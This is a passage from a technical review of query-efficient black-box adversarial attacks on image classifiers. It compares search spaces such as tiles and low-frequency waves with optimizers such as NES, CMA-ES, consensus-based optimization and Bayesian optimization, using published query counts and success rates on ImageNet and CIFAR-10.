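The large saving on CIFAR-10 depends on how small the perturbation has to be. The decoder version needed 991 queries to get below a fixed l2 threshold, while the bilinear version needed 835. With a lower initial weight on the loss, the decoder version again needed fewer queries, 346 compared with 1,006 for the bilinear version.

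On ImageNet, the decoder performed only slightly better than bilinear upsampling, even though it had the advantage of being trained on about 9,000 pictures from the same ten classes as the attacked images and their targets. Tu and colleagues therefore recommend bilinear upsampling, which also needs no training, for practical robustness tests.

### Where a smaller space helped little or hurt

Shrinking the search space helps least on small images. On CIFAR-10, SimBA needed 10% more queries with waves than with pixels, and AutoZOOM saved less than half of its queries with a sixteenth as many variables. This may be because a budget of 10,000 queries already allows about three for each value in a CIFAR-10 image. SimBA-DCT's search space may also have been too small, because the method wasn't retuned for CIFAR-10. If it kept the ImageNet rule of starting with the lowest eighth of the frequencies,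 it began with only 48 waves.

A search space chosen for one network may also suit another poorly. Ilyas and colleagues ran the tiled bandit attack on VGG16 with the settings they had found for Inception v3. Under the l2 bound, it failed on 17.2% of images, while NES failed on 11.6%. The bandit attack used fewer queries when it succeeded, but with each failure counted as 10,000 queries, the averages were almost equal, at about 2,210 for the bandit attack and 2,260 for NES. VGG16 takes smaller images, so the 6-pixel tiles were a third wider relative to the image and may have been too coarse. But Ilyas and colleagues didn't run the bandit attack without tiles on this network, so the other settings could equally be responsible. The image-selection bug that Andriushchenko and colleagues later found may also have inflated the failure rate.

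These results suggest that, on ImageNet, a suitable low-frequency or tiled space saves queries on most images. This held for optimizers as different as NES, the bandit attack and SimBA. The broader premise that a smaller space saves queries with any optimizer is too strong. SimBA on CIFAR-10 is a mild counterexample, and in SimBA's targeted attacks on ImageNet, the smaller space lowered the median number of queries but raised the mean and the failure rate.

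The saving ranged from 1.3-fold for SimBA's untargeted mean, to a little under twofold for NES and the bandit attack, to about fifteenfold or more for AutoZOOM. The networks, goals and spaces differed between these tests, so the optimizer can't explain all of the variation. But the attacks that did worst on full-size images, AutoZOOM and the genetic algorithm, also had the largest reported gains, so those gains would be a poor guide to how much tiles or waves help an optimizer that already works well on separate pixels.

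## Same search space, different evolutionary optimizers

If the search space accounts for most of the saved queries, optimizers should do about equally well when they search the same tiles or waves. Several groups have tested this with evolutionary optimizers, which change one or more trial perturbations at random and favour those that lower the loss. The better optimizers perform similarly on easy untargeted attacks, but they can differ by a factor of five or more on harder ones.

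### How the optimizers work

Each method below minimizes a loss L(z) over m variables, such as the values of the tiles.

NES keeps a single point z and estimates the gradient there. The attacker draws N random directions ξ₁, …, ξ_N from a standard normal distribution and submits the images that correspond to z + σξₙ, where σ is a small number. The estimate and the step are

g = (1/(Nσ)) × Σ L(z + σξₙ) ξₙ

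z ← z − ηg

where η is the step size. For small σ, L(z + σξ) is roughly L(z) + σ(∇L · ξ). When multiplied by ξ, the first term averages to zero and the second to σ∇L, so g equals the gradient on average. With few samples, the first term doesn't cancel completely and adds a lot of noise. Attackers therefore usually submit each direction together with its opposite, which removes that term.

The (1+1)-ES doesn't estimate a gradient. The attacker adds a random change to z, submits the result and keeps it only if the loss is no higher:

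z′ = z + sh

z ← z′ if L(z′) ≤ L(z)

Here h is a random vector and s is the step size. A common rule doubles s after a success and multiplies it by 0.84 after a failure, so s stays steady when one trial in five succeeds. Meunier and colleagues drew the entries of h from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution. About 6% of the entries exceed 10 in absolute value, so on a 50 × 50 grid with three colour channels, one step moves nearly 480 of the 7,500 values by more than ten times s. Many of these values end up at the perturbation limit, where the values of strong l-infinity perturbations tend to be.

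CMA-ES draws a whole generation of points from a Gaussian with mean μ, step size s and covariance matrix C. Each point is zᵢ = μ + s yᵢ, where yᵢ comes from a normal distribution with covariance C. The algorithm ranks the points by loss, moves the mean towards the better ones and stretches C in the directions where they lie:

μ ← Σ wᵢ zᵢ

C ← (1 − c)C + c Σ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ

The sums cover the better half of the points. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for better points, and c is a learning rate. This is a simplified version; the full algorithm also adjusts s and tracks the mean's recent movement.

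The matrix C has m(m + 1)/2 separate entries, which is about 28 million for the 50 × 50 grid and 36 billion for all the values of an Inception v3 image. Full CMA-ES is therefore practical on tiles but not on whole images. Diagonal CMA stores only the m variances, so it can learn which variables need larger changes but not which ones should change together.

Even on tiles, CMA-ES hardly changes its covariance matrix C in the first 630 queries. With 7,500 variables, the usual settings give about 30 points per generation, so 630 queries allow only 21 generations, and the learning rate for C is below one in a million. If CMA-ES beats another optimizer at that stage, the likely reasons are how it ranks and averages points and how it adjusts its step size.

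Consensus-based optimization (CBO) moves a swarm of points x₁, …, x_N towards a weighted average:

c = Σ xₙ exp(−αL(xₙ)) / Σ exp(−αL(xₙ))

xₙ ← xₙ − τ(xₙ − c) + √τ σ (xₙ − c) ⊙ ξₙ

In these formulas, c is the average, called the consensus point, τ is the step size, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A larger α gives more weight to the best points. If two points have losses of 0.2 and 0.4 and α is 10, the better one gets 88% of the weight. The random part of each move is proportional to the distance from c, so distant points explore widely and the random moves shrink as the points gather.

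Roith and colleagues also tested consensus hopping, which places every point at c and then scatters the points around it with a fixed amount of noise. They proved that consensus hopping and NES both approximate gradient descent when the noise is small and the samples are many. The two methods weight their samples differently, but this had almost no effect on query counts. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, consensus hopping averaged 1,389.5 queries and NES averaged 1,388.4.

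### Evolution strategies on the same tiles

Meunier and colleagues compared evolution strategies on Inception v3 with an l-infinity bound of 0.05 and a 50 × 50 grid of tiles. In untargeted attacks, their strategies averaged between 485 and 630 queries, and the bandit attack averaged 995. The least efficient strategy needed only 1.3 times as many queries as the most efficient, while the bandit attack needed 1.6 to 2.1 times as many as they did. This supports the premise that optimizers differ little, at least among evolution strategies.

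Even the ranking within that narrow range depends on how one counts failures. The Cauchy (1+1)-ES averaged 510 queries and failed on 2.7% of images, while CMA-ES averaged 630 and failed on 0.8%. If these averages cover only successful attacks, counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the average to about 766 for the Cauchy (1+1)-ES and 705 for CMA-ES, which puts CMA-ES ahead.

Changing how the tiles encode the perturbation mattered about as much as changing the strategy. On a 30 × 30 grid, diagonal CMA averaged 533 queries when each tile could take any value within the bound, and 424 when each tile had to be −ε or +ε. The median fell from 189 queries to 20. Some of the difference between strategies may come from the encoding, because Meunier and colleagues used both.

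The narrow range also describes only their better methods. Several other optimizers they tried on tiles were weaker, including pure random search, a (1+1)-ES with normal instead of Cauchy noise, and differential evolution, which builds new trial points from the differences between existing ones. Comparing only methods that already work well makes optimizers look more alike than they are.

The strategies differed much more clearly on targeted attacks. With a budget of 100,000 queries, success rates ranged from 64.2% to 100%. CMA-ES succeeded on every image with a mean of 6,662 queries. Diagonal CMA had nearly the same mean, 6,768, but failed on 6% of images. Counting each failure as 100,000 queries would raise its mean to about 12,400, nearly double that of CMA-ES. By the same count, the least successful strategy would average at least 35,800 queries, over five times as many as CMA-ES, even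 if its successes had taken none.

Roith and colleagues point out that the Cauchy (1+1)-ES performs poorly on targeted attacks, even though it did very well on untargeted ones.

### CBO and NES on low-resolution grids

Roith and colleagues ran CBO and NES on the same low-resolution grids, with an l-infinity bound of 0.05. The untargeted attacks used 10,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 10,000 queries, and the targeted attacks had a budget of 100,000 queries. The means and medians in the table cover successful attacks only.

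| Attack | Network | NES failure rate | NES mean | NES median | CBO failure rate | CBO mean | CBO median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Inception v3 | 1.6% | 1,388 | 1,072 | 1.5% | 417 | 120 |
| Untargeted | ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 1,044 | 715 | 0.1% | 250 | 70 |
| Untargeted | VGG-16-BN | 0.1% | 729 | 154 | 0.01% | 140 | 10 |
| Targeted | Inception v3 | 1.7% | 10,164 | 7,651 | 3.5% | 14,478 | 7,800 |
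| Targeted | ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 5,931 | 5,305 | 0.9% | 6,321 | 3,730 |
| Targeted | VGG-16-BN | 0.1% | 4,662 | 4,234 | 0.2% | 3,591 | 2,239 |

In the untargeted attacks, NES needed 3.3 to 5.2 times as many queries as CBO. This gap is much larger than the one between the evolution strategies of Meunier and colleagues, although here too both optimizers search the same space.

Much of the gap may come from the starting points. CBO starts with a swarm of random patterns, any of which might already fool the classifier. Its median on VGG-16-BN was 10 queries, or one batch, so half of the images needed little or no optimization. NES starts from the unchanged image and uses 51 queries per step, 50 to estimate the gradient and one to check the result. Its median of 154 on the same network corresponds to three steps. An attacker who tried ten random tiled patterns before starting NES would probably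 fool the classifier on many of the same images just as quickly.

Random patterns rarely produce one particular wrong class out of 999, so this head start helps much less in targeted attacks. CBO lost its lead on Inception v3, where it averaged 42% more queries than NES and failed about twice as often. It kept a smaller lead on VGG-16-BN. On ResNet-50, its median query count was lower than that of NES but its mean was higher, because it needed few queries on most images and very many on the rest.

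Roith and colleagues suggest that the slow cases arise because the consensus point, an average of points within the perturbation bound, tends to lie well inside the bound, while strong perturbations lie at the edge. If one point changes a tile by +ε and another by −ε, their average changes it by less than either. In a two-variable toy problem where a targeted attack could succeed only in a small area at the edge, NES reached that area and CBO did not.

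CBO did succeed in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where the optimizers searched every pixel value. It averaged 494 queries, compared with 840 for diagonal CMA and 1,823 for NES, and all three succeeded on every image. NES therefore needed 3.7 times as many queries as CBO. Targeted attacks are easier on CIFAR-10, though, because it has only nine wrong classes.

The ImageNet tables of Roith and colleagues also list results for CMA-ES and diagonal CMA, copied from Meunier and colleagues. For untargeted attacks on Inception v3, CMA-ES needed 630 queries on a 50 × 50 grid (7,500 variables) and diagonal CMA needed 533 on a 30 × 30 grid (2,700 variables), so the two differ in search space as well as optimizer. CBO needed 417 queries, but its lead over CMA-ES is uncertain because the figures come from separate experiments. On targeted attacks, CMA-ES needed fewer than half as many queries as CBO and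 never failed.

### Low-frequency waves

CBO did much worse when Roith and colleagues replaced tiles with low-frequency waves. They used untargeted ImageNet attacks with an l2 bound of 3 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Their example uses 28 × 28 frequencies, which gives slightly fewer variables than a 30 × 30 grid of tiles. The table gives the results for Inception v3, and its mean over all runs includes failed attacks.

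| Attack | Success rate | Mean over successes | Mean over all runs | Mean l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 68.7% | 3,418 | 5,443 | 3.0 |
| CBO | 19.6% | 1,175 | 8,243 | 2.9 |
| CBO with wave noise | 59.1% | 1,223 | 4,757 | 3.1 |
| SimBA-DCT, re-run | 86.9% | 2,112 | 2,982 | 4.6 |

Standard CBO adds noise to all the wave strengths at once. In the modified version, each random change is a single wave, as in SimBA. This raised the success rate from 19.6% to 59.1% without changing the rule that pulls the swarm together. The noise also no longer shrinks as a point approaches the consensus, and its waves follow SimBA's order, which can eventually reach higher frequencies. The modification may therefore have enlarged the search space as well as changed the proposal distribution.

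Roith and colleagues conclude that the modified CBO still performs worse than NES. Its success rate is lower, but it also uses fewer queries on average over all runs. The same holds on ResNet-50, where the means are 3,101 queries for modified CBO and 3,320 for NES, and on VGG-16-BN, where they are 2,268 and 2,613. Modified CBO is therefore the better choice for an attacker who wants to save queries and can accept more failures, while NES is better for fooling the classifier on as many images as possible.

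SimBA-DCT has the best results in the table, but it was allowed to change the image more. NES and CBO had to keep the l2 length of the perturbation within 3, while SimBA's perturbations averaged 4.6. With SimBA's usual step size of 0.2, a length of 3 allows 225 accepted steps and a length of 4.6 takes 529. Some of SimBA's successful attacks would have failed under the same limit, so the comparison doesn't show that its simple accept-or-reject rule is better than NES.

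Roith and colleagues ran SimBA-DCT themselves and got a success rate of 86.9%, below the published 97.8%. They suggest that they may have attacked different images, but the choice of network is a simpler explanation. They list the published figure under Inception v3, whereas *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* reports it for ResNet-50 and describes Inception v3 as noticeably harder to attack. The original experiment also allowed 10,000 iterations rather than 10,000 queries, and each iteration can take two queries.

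Their CIFAR-10 results contain a similar mismatch. In untargeted attacks over waves, CBO averaged 173 queries and NES 314. The table lists these beside 353 for SimBA-DCT, which appears to come from targeted attacks, which are harder. The comparison between CBO and NES is still sound. Counting CBO's few failures at the full query budget raises its average to 193, which is still lower than that of NES.

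### Squares and single pixels

An optimizer can do badly in a very small search space. NES failed on 29.6% of images and CBO on 20.9% when attacking Inception v3 in the 150-variable space of squares that Roith and colleagues defined. Both failed on less than 2% of images on the low-resolution grids, which have many more variables.

NES is poorly suited to this space because its trial changes are tiny. With the default σ of 0.001, a trial typically moves a square by 0.1% of the image's width, or about 0.3 pixels on Inception v3, so most edges stay on the same pixel and the classifier receives almost the same image. A larger σ might have helped, so this result depends on the settings as well as the method.

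Roith and colleagues then let CBO search every pixel value but made each random change a square. The failure rate fell from 20.9% to 1.2%, and the mean number of queries over all runs fell from 2,388 to 344. The search had about 1,800 times as many variables, so the saving can't come from a smaller space. They also cut the swarm from 50 points to 10 and gave more weight to the best points, so the square changes may not account for all of the improvement.

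CBO's pull towards the consensus point still helped. In 50 attacks with square noise, removing it turned the swarm into independent random searches and raised the average number of queries. But averaging also has a drawback with squares, because a blend of several square patterns no longer uses the full perturbation bound. The Square Attack, which never averages, remained slightly ahead of CBO, with a mean of 197 queries and a failure rate of 0.3%.

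Optimizers performed differently even on one-pixel attacks, which have just five variables. Roith and colleagues attacked the older network AlexNet with up to 40,000 queries per image. NES succeeded on 1.7% of images, the Cauchy (1+1)-ES on 5.9%, CBO on 15.0% and differential evolution on 15.4%. The loss changes abruptly from one pixel to the next, so a local gradient estimate is a poor guide to where to move. A population spread over the image is more likely to find a vulnerable pixel.

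### Why two studies of NES and CMA-ES disagree

In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) compared a (1+1)-ES, NES and CMA-ES on a 32 × 32 grid of tiles, which gives 3,072 variables. All three had a budget of 10,000 queries and an l-infinity bound of 0.05. The table gives their untargeted results on Inception v3.

| Optimizer | Success rate | Mean over successes | Mean over all runs | Median |
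|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-ES | 69.5% | 114 | 3,127 | 32 |
| NES | 86.9% | 528 | 1,766 | 71 |
| CMA-ES | 98.9% | 346 | 451 | 53 |

CMA-ES needed about a quarter as many queries as NES and a seventh as many as the (1+1)-ES, averaged over all runs. The (1+1)-ES looks efficient if only successful runs are averaged, because it either succeeded almost immediately or not at all. Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES did better because it uses a population. This explanation fits the fact that CMA-ES learns its covariance matrix slowly, since ranking and averaging 25 points can help from the start.

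On the same network, Roith and colleagues measured a success rate of 98.4% for NES instead of 86.9%, but a median of 1,072 queries instead of 71. They could not identify the cause and consider the two sets of results incomparable. Differences in how the two groups set up NES could explain much of the discrepancy.

The low median probably comes from the starting point. Qiu and colleagues drew the initial tile values from a standard normal distribution and clipped them to between −0.05 and 0.05. About 96% of the values were therefore at one of the limits, so the attack began with a strong random pattern. Roith and colleagues started NES from the unchanged image and had to build up a perturbation over many steps.

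The lower success rate probably comes from the gradient estimate. Qiu and colleagues gave NES a population of one, so each estimate used a single random direction. Roith and colleagues used 50 samples in opposite pairs, which makes the estimate much more accurate and removes the error caused by the constant part of the loss.

This handicap had a much larger effect in targeted attacks on ResNet-50. Within 10,000 queries, the NES of Qiu and colleagues succeeded on 4.2% of images, the (1+1)-ES on 6.2% and CMA-ES on 77.1%. The NES of Roith and colleagues had succeeded on about half of its images after 5,305 queries. The two groups used different images and possibly different grids, but these seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. An optimizer's settings can evidently matter as much as the choice of optimizer, so the very poor NES result is weak evidence of how a well-tuned version would perform.

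### When the choice of optimizer matters

Qiu and colleagues also varied the perturbation bound on ResNet-50 while keeping the grid and budget fixed. Each cell below gives the success rate and the median query count, counting each failure as 10,000 queries.

| l-infinity bound | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.1%, 10,000 | 35.7%, 10,000 | 83.5%, 1,276 |
| 0.03 | 48.6%, 10,000 | 71.0%, 687 | 99.6%, 335 |
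| 0.05 | 70.7%, 17 | 89.8%, 19 | 99.9%, 21 |
| 0.09 | 95.3%, 2 | 98.9%, 1 | 100%, 1 |

At the usual perturbation bound of 0.05, the three optimizers have almost the same median query counts, because one of the first twenty or so patterns fools the classifier on half of the images, before any optimizer has learned much. At 0.03, the CMA-ES median is half that of NES, and the (1+1)-ES fails on most images. Reporting only medians at the usual bound could therefore make the optimizers look nearly equivalent, even though they differ greatly on the harder half of the images.

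An attack can also be so hard that every optimizer fails. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, compared several evolutionary and swarm methods on all the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images. Each method had 500 points and up to 500 iterations. At a perturbation bound of 0.01, differential evolution and a genetic algorithm both succeeded in 2.6% of runs, always on the first query. At 0.1 and 0.2, most methods fooled the classifier on most images. Zarzecki and Arabas also ran a simple local search from many random seeds and found many successful perturbations of varying quality. Optimizers can therefore succeed with different perturbations, and a method that settles on the nearest solution may miss a better one.

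The best optimizer can also change with the perturbation bound. *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020) restricted three attacks to the same 1,000 pixels of each CIFAR-10 image. The three were an attack built on BOBYQA, which fits a linear model to the loss, the Square Attack, reduced to squares of a single pixel, and the Parsimonious attack, which switches pixels between −ε and +ε. With large bounds, the Square and Parsimonious attacks performed almost identically. At a bound of 0.05, the Parsimonious attack was more efficient, and at smaller bounds BOBYQA had the highest success rate. Ughi and colleagues attribute this to BOBYQA's linear model being more accurate for small changes.

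Adversarial training also changed the ranking. In targeted ImageNet attacks with a bound of 0.1 and 15,000 queries, Ughi and colleagues found that the Square Attack did best on a normally trained network. On an adversarially trained one, it succeeded on 7% of images, compared with 24% for BOBYQA and 33% for the Parsimonious attack. Each attack used its own blocks of pixels, so the search space may partly explain the change in ranking.

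With enough queries, a good optimizer can attack small images without a reduced search space. Roith and colleagues used CBO to attack an adversarially trained network, searching over every pixel of handwritten-digit images with up to a million queries per image. CBO reduced the network's accuracy to 88.53%, close to the Square Attack's 88.25% and slightly lower than the 89.62% from a standard attack that uses the network's gradients. These figures measure how often CBO eventually succeeds, not how many queries it needs.

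Optimizers therefore differ little within one search space only under limited conditions. Among the better evolution strategies on tiles in untargeted ImageNet attacks, the choice of optimizer changed the mean number of queries by a factor of about 1.3. The differences are larger for targeted attacks and tight bounds, where an attack has to learn from hundreds or thousands of query results. They are also larger when an optimizer's random changes don't suit the search space, as with NES on squares. In those cases, attacks would still differ greatly even if they all used the same tiles or waves.

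## Bayesian optimization and its need for few dimensions

NES and CBO can search every pixel value, so a smaller search space is optional for them. Bayesian optimization uses all past query results to predict the loss at points the attacker hasn't tried, and until recently most researchers thought this was practical only with few variables. Bayesian attacks therefore nearly always come with a small search space, which makes it hard to say why they need so few queries. Running other optimizers in the same space and searching that space at random are two controls that can help.

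### How the attack picks its next query

The attacker needs a model that predicts the margin at a new point and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which treats the margins at all points as jointly normal, with a correlation that falls as two points move apart. Suppose that before any queries every margin has mean m and standard deviation s. After t queries with margins L = (L₁, …, L_t), the prediction at a new point z and its variance are

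μ(z) = m + kᵀK⁻¹(L − m)

σ²(z) = s² − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here K is the t × t table of covariances between past points, and k lists the covariances between z and each past point. An acquisition rule then scores every possible next query. A common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a query would beat the lowest margin so far, L*, counting no improvement as zero:

EI(z) = (L* − μ)Φ(a) + σφ(a), where a = (L* − μ)/σ

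Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density function of the standard normal. In the invented example below, m is 0.40, s is 0.20 and the only query so far gave a margin of 0.20.

| Correlation with the past query | Predicted margin | Uncertainty (σ) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same point) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.030 |
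| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

Of these four, the rule picks the point with a correlation of 0.5. Closer points have better predictions but less room for surprise. The whole attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker submits a few random points from the small search space.
2. The attacker fits the Gaussian process to all the answers so far.
3. A numerical search finds the point with the highest acquisition score. This takes computing time but no queries.
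4. The attacker enlarges that point to a full-size perturbation, for instance by tiling, brings it within the bound and submits the image.
5. If the classifier is still right, the attacker adds the answer to the data and returns to step 2.

### Why full-size images seemed out of reach

The model predicts well only near past queries, and in a space with many dimensions almost every point is far from them. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, two random points in d dimensions are typically about √(d/6) apart. Most of these attacks use the Matérn 5/2 correlation. With a length scale (the distance over which correlation fades) of 0.5, two points that far apart have a correlation of 0.44 in two dimensions, 0.009 in 20, and practically zero in 972. When correlations are that low, the model predicts the same margin with the same uncertainty nearly everywhere, so using it to choose the next query is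 little better than guessing.

Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020), in *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack*, add that the computation needed to maximize the acquisition score accurately grows exponentially with the number of variables. They put the usual range for Gaussian processes at about 20 variables or fewer, and consider even 192 variables very high. The time to refit the model also grows with the cube of the number of queries, which limits the query budget whatever the size of the image. Refitting after 10,000 queries takes about 1,000 times as long as after 1,000.

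Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, therefore called a direct search over Inception v3's 268,203 input values practically infeasible, so there is no full-size ImageNet baseline to show how many queries tiles save a Bayesian attack. They could vary the size of the search space on handwritten digits, where the full space has only 784 variables. Smaller grids did better than the full space, except for a grid of nine variables, which was too coarse and lowered the success rate.

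### A score-based attack with 200 queries

On ImageNet, Shukla and colleagues searched over tiles, using a small validation set to choose among ten grids with 48 to 972 variables. They then ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 images with an l-infinity bound of 0.05. The table shows their results with a budget of 200 queries. The last column is calculated from the success rates and means.

| Network | Attack | Success rate | Mean over successes | Median | Mean with 200 queries per failure |
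|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Bandit | 56.6% | 44 | 20 | 112 |
| ResNet-50 | Parsimonious | 72.3% | 79 | 73 | 113 |
| ResNet-50 | Bayesian | 74.2% | 17 | 6 | 64 |
| Inception v3 | Bandit | 66.4% | 40 | 16 | 94 |
| Inception v3 | Parsimonious | 70.8% | 80 | 73 | 115 |
| Inception v3 | Bayesian | 81.6% | 13 | 6 | 47 |
| VGG-16-BN | Bandit | 62.1% | 45 | 20 | 104 |
| VGG-16-BN | Parsimonious | 60.2% | 84 | 74 | 130 |
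| VGG-16-BN | Bayesian | 63.0% | 22 | 6 | 88 |

Shukla and colleagues report that their Bayesian attack uses about 80% fewer queries than the Parsimonious attack. If each failed attack is counted as having used the full query budget, the saving falls to between 32% and 59%. With more than 1,000 queries, both the bandit and Parsimonious attacks overtook the Bayesian attack.

The competing attacks used different search spaces from Bayesian optimization. NES searched every pixel and used 100 queries per step, so it could take only two steps. It succeeded on at most 20% of images. The bandit attack used finer tiles, and the Parsimonious attack used a coarse-to-fine grid. Both ran with settings recommended for much larger query budgets.

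The median of 6 raises a bigger doubt about whether the Gaussian process helped. The attack begins with five random patterns, and the published algorithm first checks for success on the sixth query, so six is the lowest possible count. At least half of the successful attacks ended there, when the Gaussian process had up to 972 length scales to fit from five query results. A sixth random pattern might have worked just as often, since random tiles alone fool these networks on many images. Shukla and colleagues didn't test random search, so their results can't show how much the Gaussian process contributed.

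Andriushchenko and colleagues compared this attack with their own random search, the Square Attack. With up to 200 queries, the Square Attack's success rate was about 20% higher on all three networks. They took the Bayesian results from Shukla and colleagues, who had used different images, and ran the Square Attack on 1,000 images of their own. They give the size of the Bayesian sample as 500 images in the main text but 10,000 in the supplement, and the supplement's figure matches the original paper. Even with 500 random images, chance would rarely move a success rate by more than about four percentage points, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in how the images were prepared might contribute.

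In the same comparison, diagonal CMA on a 30 × 30 grid came close to the Bayesian attack. That grid has 2,700 variables, nearly three times as many as the largest grid used for the Bayesian attack. A fairly simple evolution strategy can therefore get similar results at this budget without modeling the loss.

### Rivals in the same reduced space

Ru and colleagues provide a better test of the optimizer because they ran targeted attacks, in which a lucky random pattern rarely succeeds, and ran some competing methods in the same search space. They used bilinear upsampling and tested three versions of Bayesian optimization. The first fits a standard Gaussian process. The second also learns the grid size. It fits a separate model to the same past queries at each size and keeps the one that explains them best, which takes no extra queries. The third uses an additive model, which splits the variables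 into groups and assumes that the loss is a sum of separate functions, one per group. This lets it learn about each group separately and makes the acquisition search easier, because the search handles one group at a time.

They compared two of these versions with AutoZOOM and GenAttack (the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues) on seven images of handwritten digits, using several grid sizes, including the full 28 × 28 pixels. The table shows the mean number of queries, with each failure counted as 1,000 queries.

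| Optimizer | Every pixel (784 variables) | 16 × 16 grid (256 variables) | Saving from the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, additive | 100 | 72 | 1.4 times |
| Bayesian, standard | 241 | 108 | 2.2 times |
| AutoZOOM | 259 | 309 | none (19% more) |
| GenAttack | 501 | 260 | 1.9 times |

This is close to the two-by-two test that most papers lack. On these digits, the optimizer mattered more than the search space. The worst optimizer needed five times as many queries as the best on full-size images and over four times as many on the grid, while switching to the grid never reduced queries by more than a factor of 2.2. The reduction also depended on the optimizer, which is consistent with an interaction between the two. However, the sample is small, and smaller search spaces tend to reduce queries less on small images than on ImageNet.

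The full-size column also shows that Bayesian optimization can work with 784 variables. The standard version succeeded in 98% of attacks at that size, and the additive version succeeded in all of them.

On CIFAR-10, the ranking depended on the size of the grid. With 192 variables, the standard Bayesian attack, AutoZOOM and GenAttack all averaged about 520 queries, counting failures in the same way, and the additive version averaged 426. With 768 variables, the standard version averaged 412, AutoZOOM 975, GenAttack 478 and the additive version 329. AutoZOOM may have done so much worse with 768 variables because of the success criterion, since AutoZOOM tries to keep the l2 length of the change small, while Ru and colleagues counted only changes within the l-infinity bound.

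On ImageNet, the Bayesian attacks and GenAttack, a genetic algorithm, all searched a 48 × 48 grid in each colour channel, or 6,912 variables, and upsampled it to the image size. The standard Bayesian attack modelled the loss with a single Gaussian process over all the variables, while the additive version assumed that the loss was a sum of functions of 27 separate groups of 256 variables. Within 2,000 queries, the additive version succeeded on 60% of 50 images, the standard version on 16% and GenAttack on 12%, a difference of only two images between the last two. The additive assumption therefore nearly quadrupled the Bayesian attack's success rate on the same grid. GenAttack also reached 60%, but needed a budget of 4,711 queries instead of 1,985. These results are evidence against the premise that optimizers differ little within one search space.

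Learning the grid size also raised the standard version's success rate from 16% to 32% on ImageNet and from 72% to 87% on CIFAR-10. The best size varied between images and even between target classes for the same image, so a fixed grid can be a poor choice for some attacks.

None of these experiments included random search. The earlier comparison with random search that Ru and colleagues cite used attacks on a spam filter with 57 input features.

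### When every answer before success is the same

*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu et al., 2021) applies Bayesian optimization to label-only attacks. Each query scores −1 if the label is still correct and 0 if it is wrong. The attack stops at the first 0, so the surrogate model is fitted only to values of −1 and can't show which failed query came closest. Shukla et al. point out that the model still tracks uncertainty, so the attack avoids points near those it has tried. But random points in a space with hundreds of variables are already far apart, so random search there would probably behave almost identically, though the paper doesn't test this.

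Shukla and colleagues searched over up to 18 × 18 values per channel, using 1,000 images and a budget of 1,000 queries. On ResNet-50, under the usual l-infinity bound of 0.05, their attack succeeded on 67.5% of images with a mean of 46 queries. Sign-OPT, a rival that searches for the direction of the nearest wrong label, succeeded on 10.3%. Only the Bayesian attack used the small space in that test. In their l2 tests, they also ran Sign-OPT over low-frequency waves similar to those in their own attack. The table shows success rates.

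| Network | l2 bound | Sign-OPT, pixels | Sign-OPT, waves | Bayesian, waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 13.7% | 14.0% | 20.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 43.5% | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| Inception v3 | 5 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 11.4% |
| Inception v3 | 20 | 22.8% | 34.8% | 39.9% |
| VGG-16-BN | 5 | 19.8% | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| VGG-16-BN | 20 | 60.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

With a bound of 20, giving Sign-OPT the waves closed 54% of its gap to the Bayesian attack on ResNet-50, 70% on Inception v3 and 90% on VGG-16-BN. With the usual bound of 5, the waves hardly helped Sign-OPT on ResNet-50 or Inception v3.

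Sign-OPT with waves needed over 900 queries on average, while the attack by Shukla and colleagues needed 49 to 110. They credit Bayesian optimization for the difference. A simpler explanation is that Sign-OPT starts with a large change and gradually shrinks it, so it normally takes many queries to get within the bound, while the Bayesian attack tries only changes within the bound and stops at the first success.

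When they kept the optimizer but replaced the waves with the same number of random patterns, the success rate on ResNet-50 fell from about 64% to 33%. The choice of patterns mattered, not only their number, as in the white-box tests of Sharma and colleagues.

*Guessing Smart* tests an attack with no optimizer. The attacker drew random perturbations of a given length and reduced that length whenever one fooled the classifier. On small ImageNet pictures with 1,000 queries each, replacing independent pixel noise with Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics, reduced the final length by 63%. *Guessing Smart* reports that this attack, meant as a dummy entry, reached the top ten in the untargeted track of a competition. The images and success criterion differ from those of Shukla and colleagues, but the result shows how much a label-only attack can gain from good patterns alone.

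### Four parameters, with and without a model

Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) compared Bayesian optimization with random search in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*. They described a whole Perlin pattern with four numbers: two wavelengths, the number of layers of detail, and the frequency of a sine function that turns the texture into bands. They attacked Inception v3 on 5,000 images with an l-infinity bound of 16/255, slightly above the usual 0.05.

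| Optimizer | Search space | Query budget | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 4 parameters | 100 | 91.6% | 7.0 |
| Bayesian | 4 parameters | 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 |
| Random choice | 4 parameters | 1,000 | 91.6% | 36.3 |
| L-BFGS | 4 parameters | 1,000 | 86.5% | 70.1 |
| Bandit | Tiles | 1,000 | 73.6% | 224 |
| Bandit | Tiles | 10,000 | 96.9% | 888 |

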